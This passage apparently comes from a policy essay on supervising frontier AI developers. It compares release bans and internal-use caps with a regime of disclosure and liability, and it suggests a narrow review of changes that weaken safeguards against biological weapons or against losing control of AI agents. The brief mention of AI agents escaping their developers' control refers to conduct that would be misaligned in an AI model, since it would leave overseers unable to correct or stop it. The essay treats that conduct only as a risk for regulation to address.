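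A ban on new releases would be easier to check and would put more pressure on the company than a typical fine. Suppose a company has $20 billion in yearly revenue and a new model would add 10%. Each day of delay would cost it about $5.5 million in sales, compared with at most $1 million a day for one ordinary violation under the FRONTIER Act. But a ban on releases would not have stopped the July attack, which came from OpenAI's internal testing.

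The best substitute is probably to ban the release of more capable models and cap internal use at its current level, with embedded evaluators checking the cap. Officials should also be able to restrict only the activity affected by the weakness. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders can apply to particular uses or groups of people, so a company with poor controls on hacking could lose permission to run hacking tests while its other work continued.

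Even a limited freeze would hurt an AI developer more than the asset cap hurt Wells Fargo. The bank was still one of the largest in the country after seven years under its cap, but a developer that could not release a better model for one year might lose most of its customers. Some might move to foreign models with weaker safeguards, and Thomas concedes that no scheme can fully control access to those. Officials would know this and might avoid freezing a large developer when a freeze was most needed.

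### The case for disclosure and liability

The alternative is to let companies adopt whatever framework they like, make them publish it with the evidence behind it, and hold them responsible for any harm. Nobody yet knows which safeguards work best, so companies should try different ones and publish the results for everyone to learn from. If a single agency reviews every framework, companies will copy whatever it last accepted, and one official's mistake could spread through the whole industry.

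Liability also gives companies a reason to act on knowledge that officials don't have. If a company knows of a 1% chance that its model will cause $1 billion of damage, and expects to pay for that damage, it should be willing to spend up to $10 million to remove the risk, even if no official knows about it. The company also has a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of, and it can act on them the day it finds them.

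Several cases support this view. Wells Fargo and the German banks still went wrong after officials had accepted their plans or models. The factories Bennear studied cut pollution, although most did not need anyone's approval. The public learned about the July attack from Hugging Face and OpenAI rather than from a supervisor. California sued about four months later, although it had no power to review frameworks.

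Disclosure and liability also avoid much of the harm that a reviewer can do. Under them, a small developer doesn't lose months in a queue, and a hostile government can't block a company by staying silent. Courts rule in public on events that have already happened, after hearing evidence from both sides.

Liability seems a better approach than prior review for most of the harm that AI could do, but it works badly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. If a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $10 billion. The company can lose only its own value, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion, and it has too little reason to prevent the disaster even if the courts work perfectly. Insurance could cover some of the difference, but an insurer would have as much trouble estimating the risk as an official would.

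If someone uses a model to help make a biological weapon, the victims may be unable to prove in court that they would not have been harmed without the model's help. Wills argues that supervision is especially useful for such society-wide risks because ordinary liability is poorly suited to them. Disclosure is also limited, since companies can redact the details outsiders need to judge a safeguard against weapons or hacking.

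A non-objection procedure could therefore be much narrower than the one for banks. It could apply only to the few largest developers and their commitments on disasters they could neither pay for nor undo. A company that wanted to change how it handles ordinary fraud or copyright complaints would publish the change and be accountable for the results. It would have to wait for officials to review a change only if it wanted to weaken, for example, its safeguards against biological weapons or against losing control of its own AI agents.
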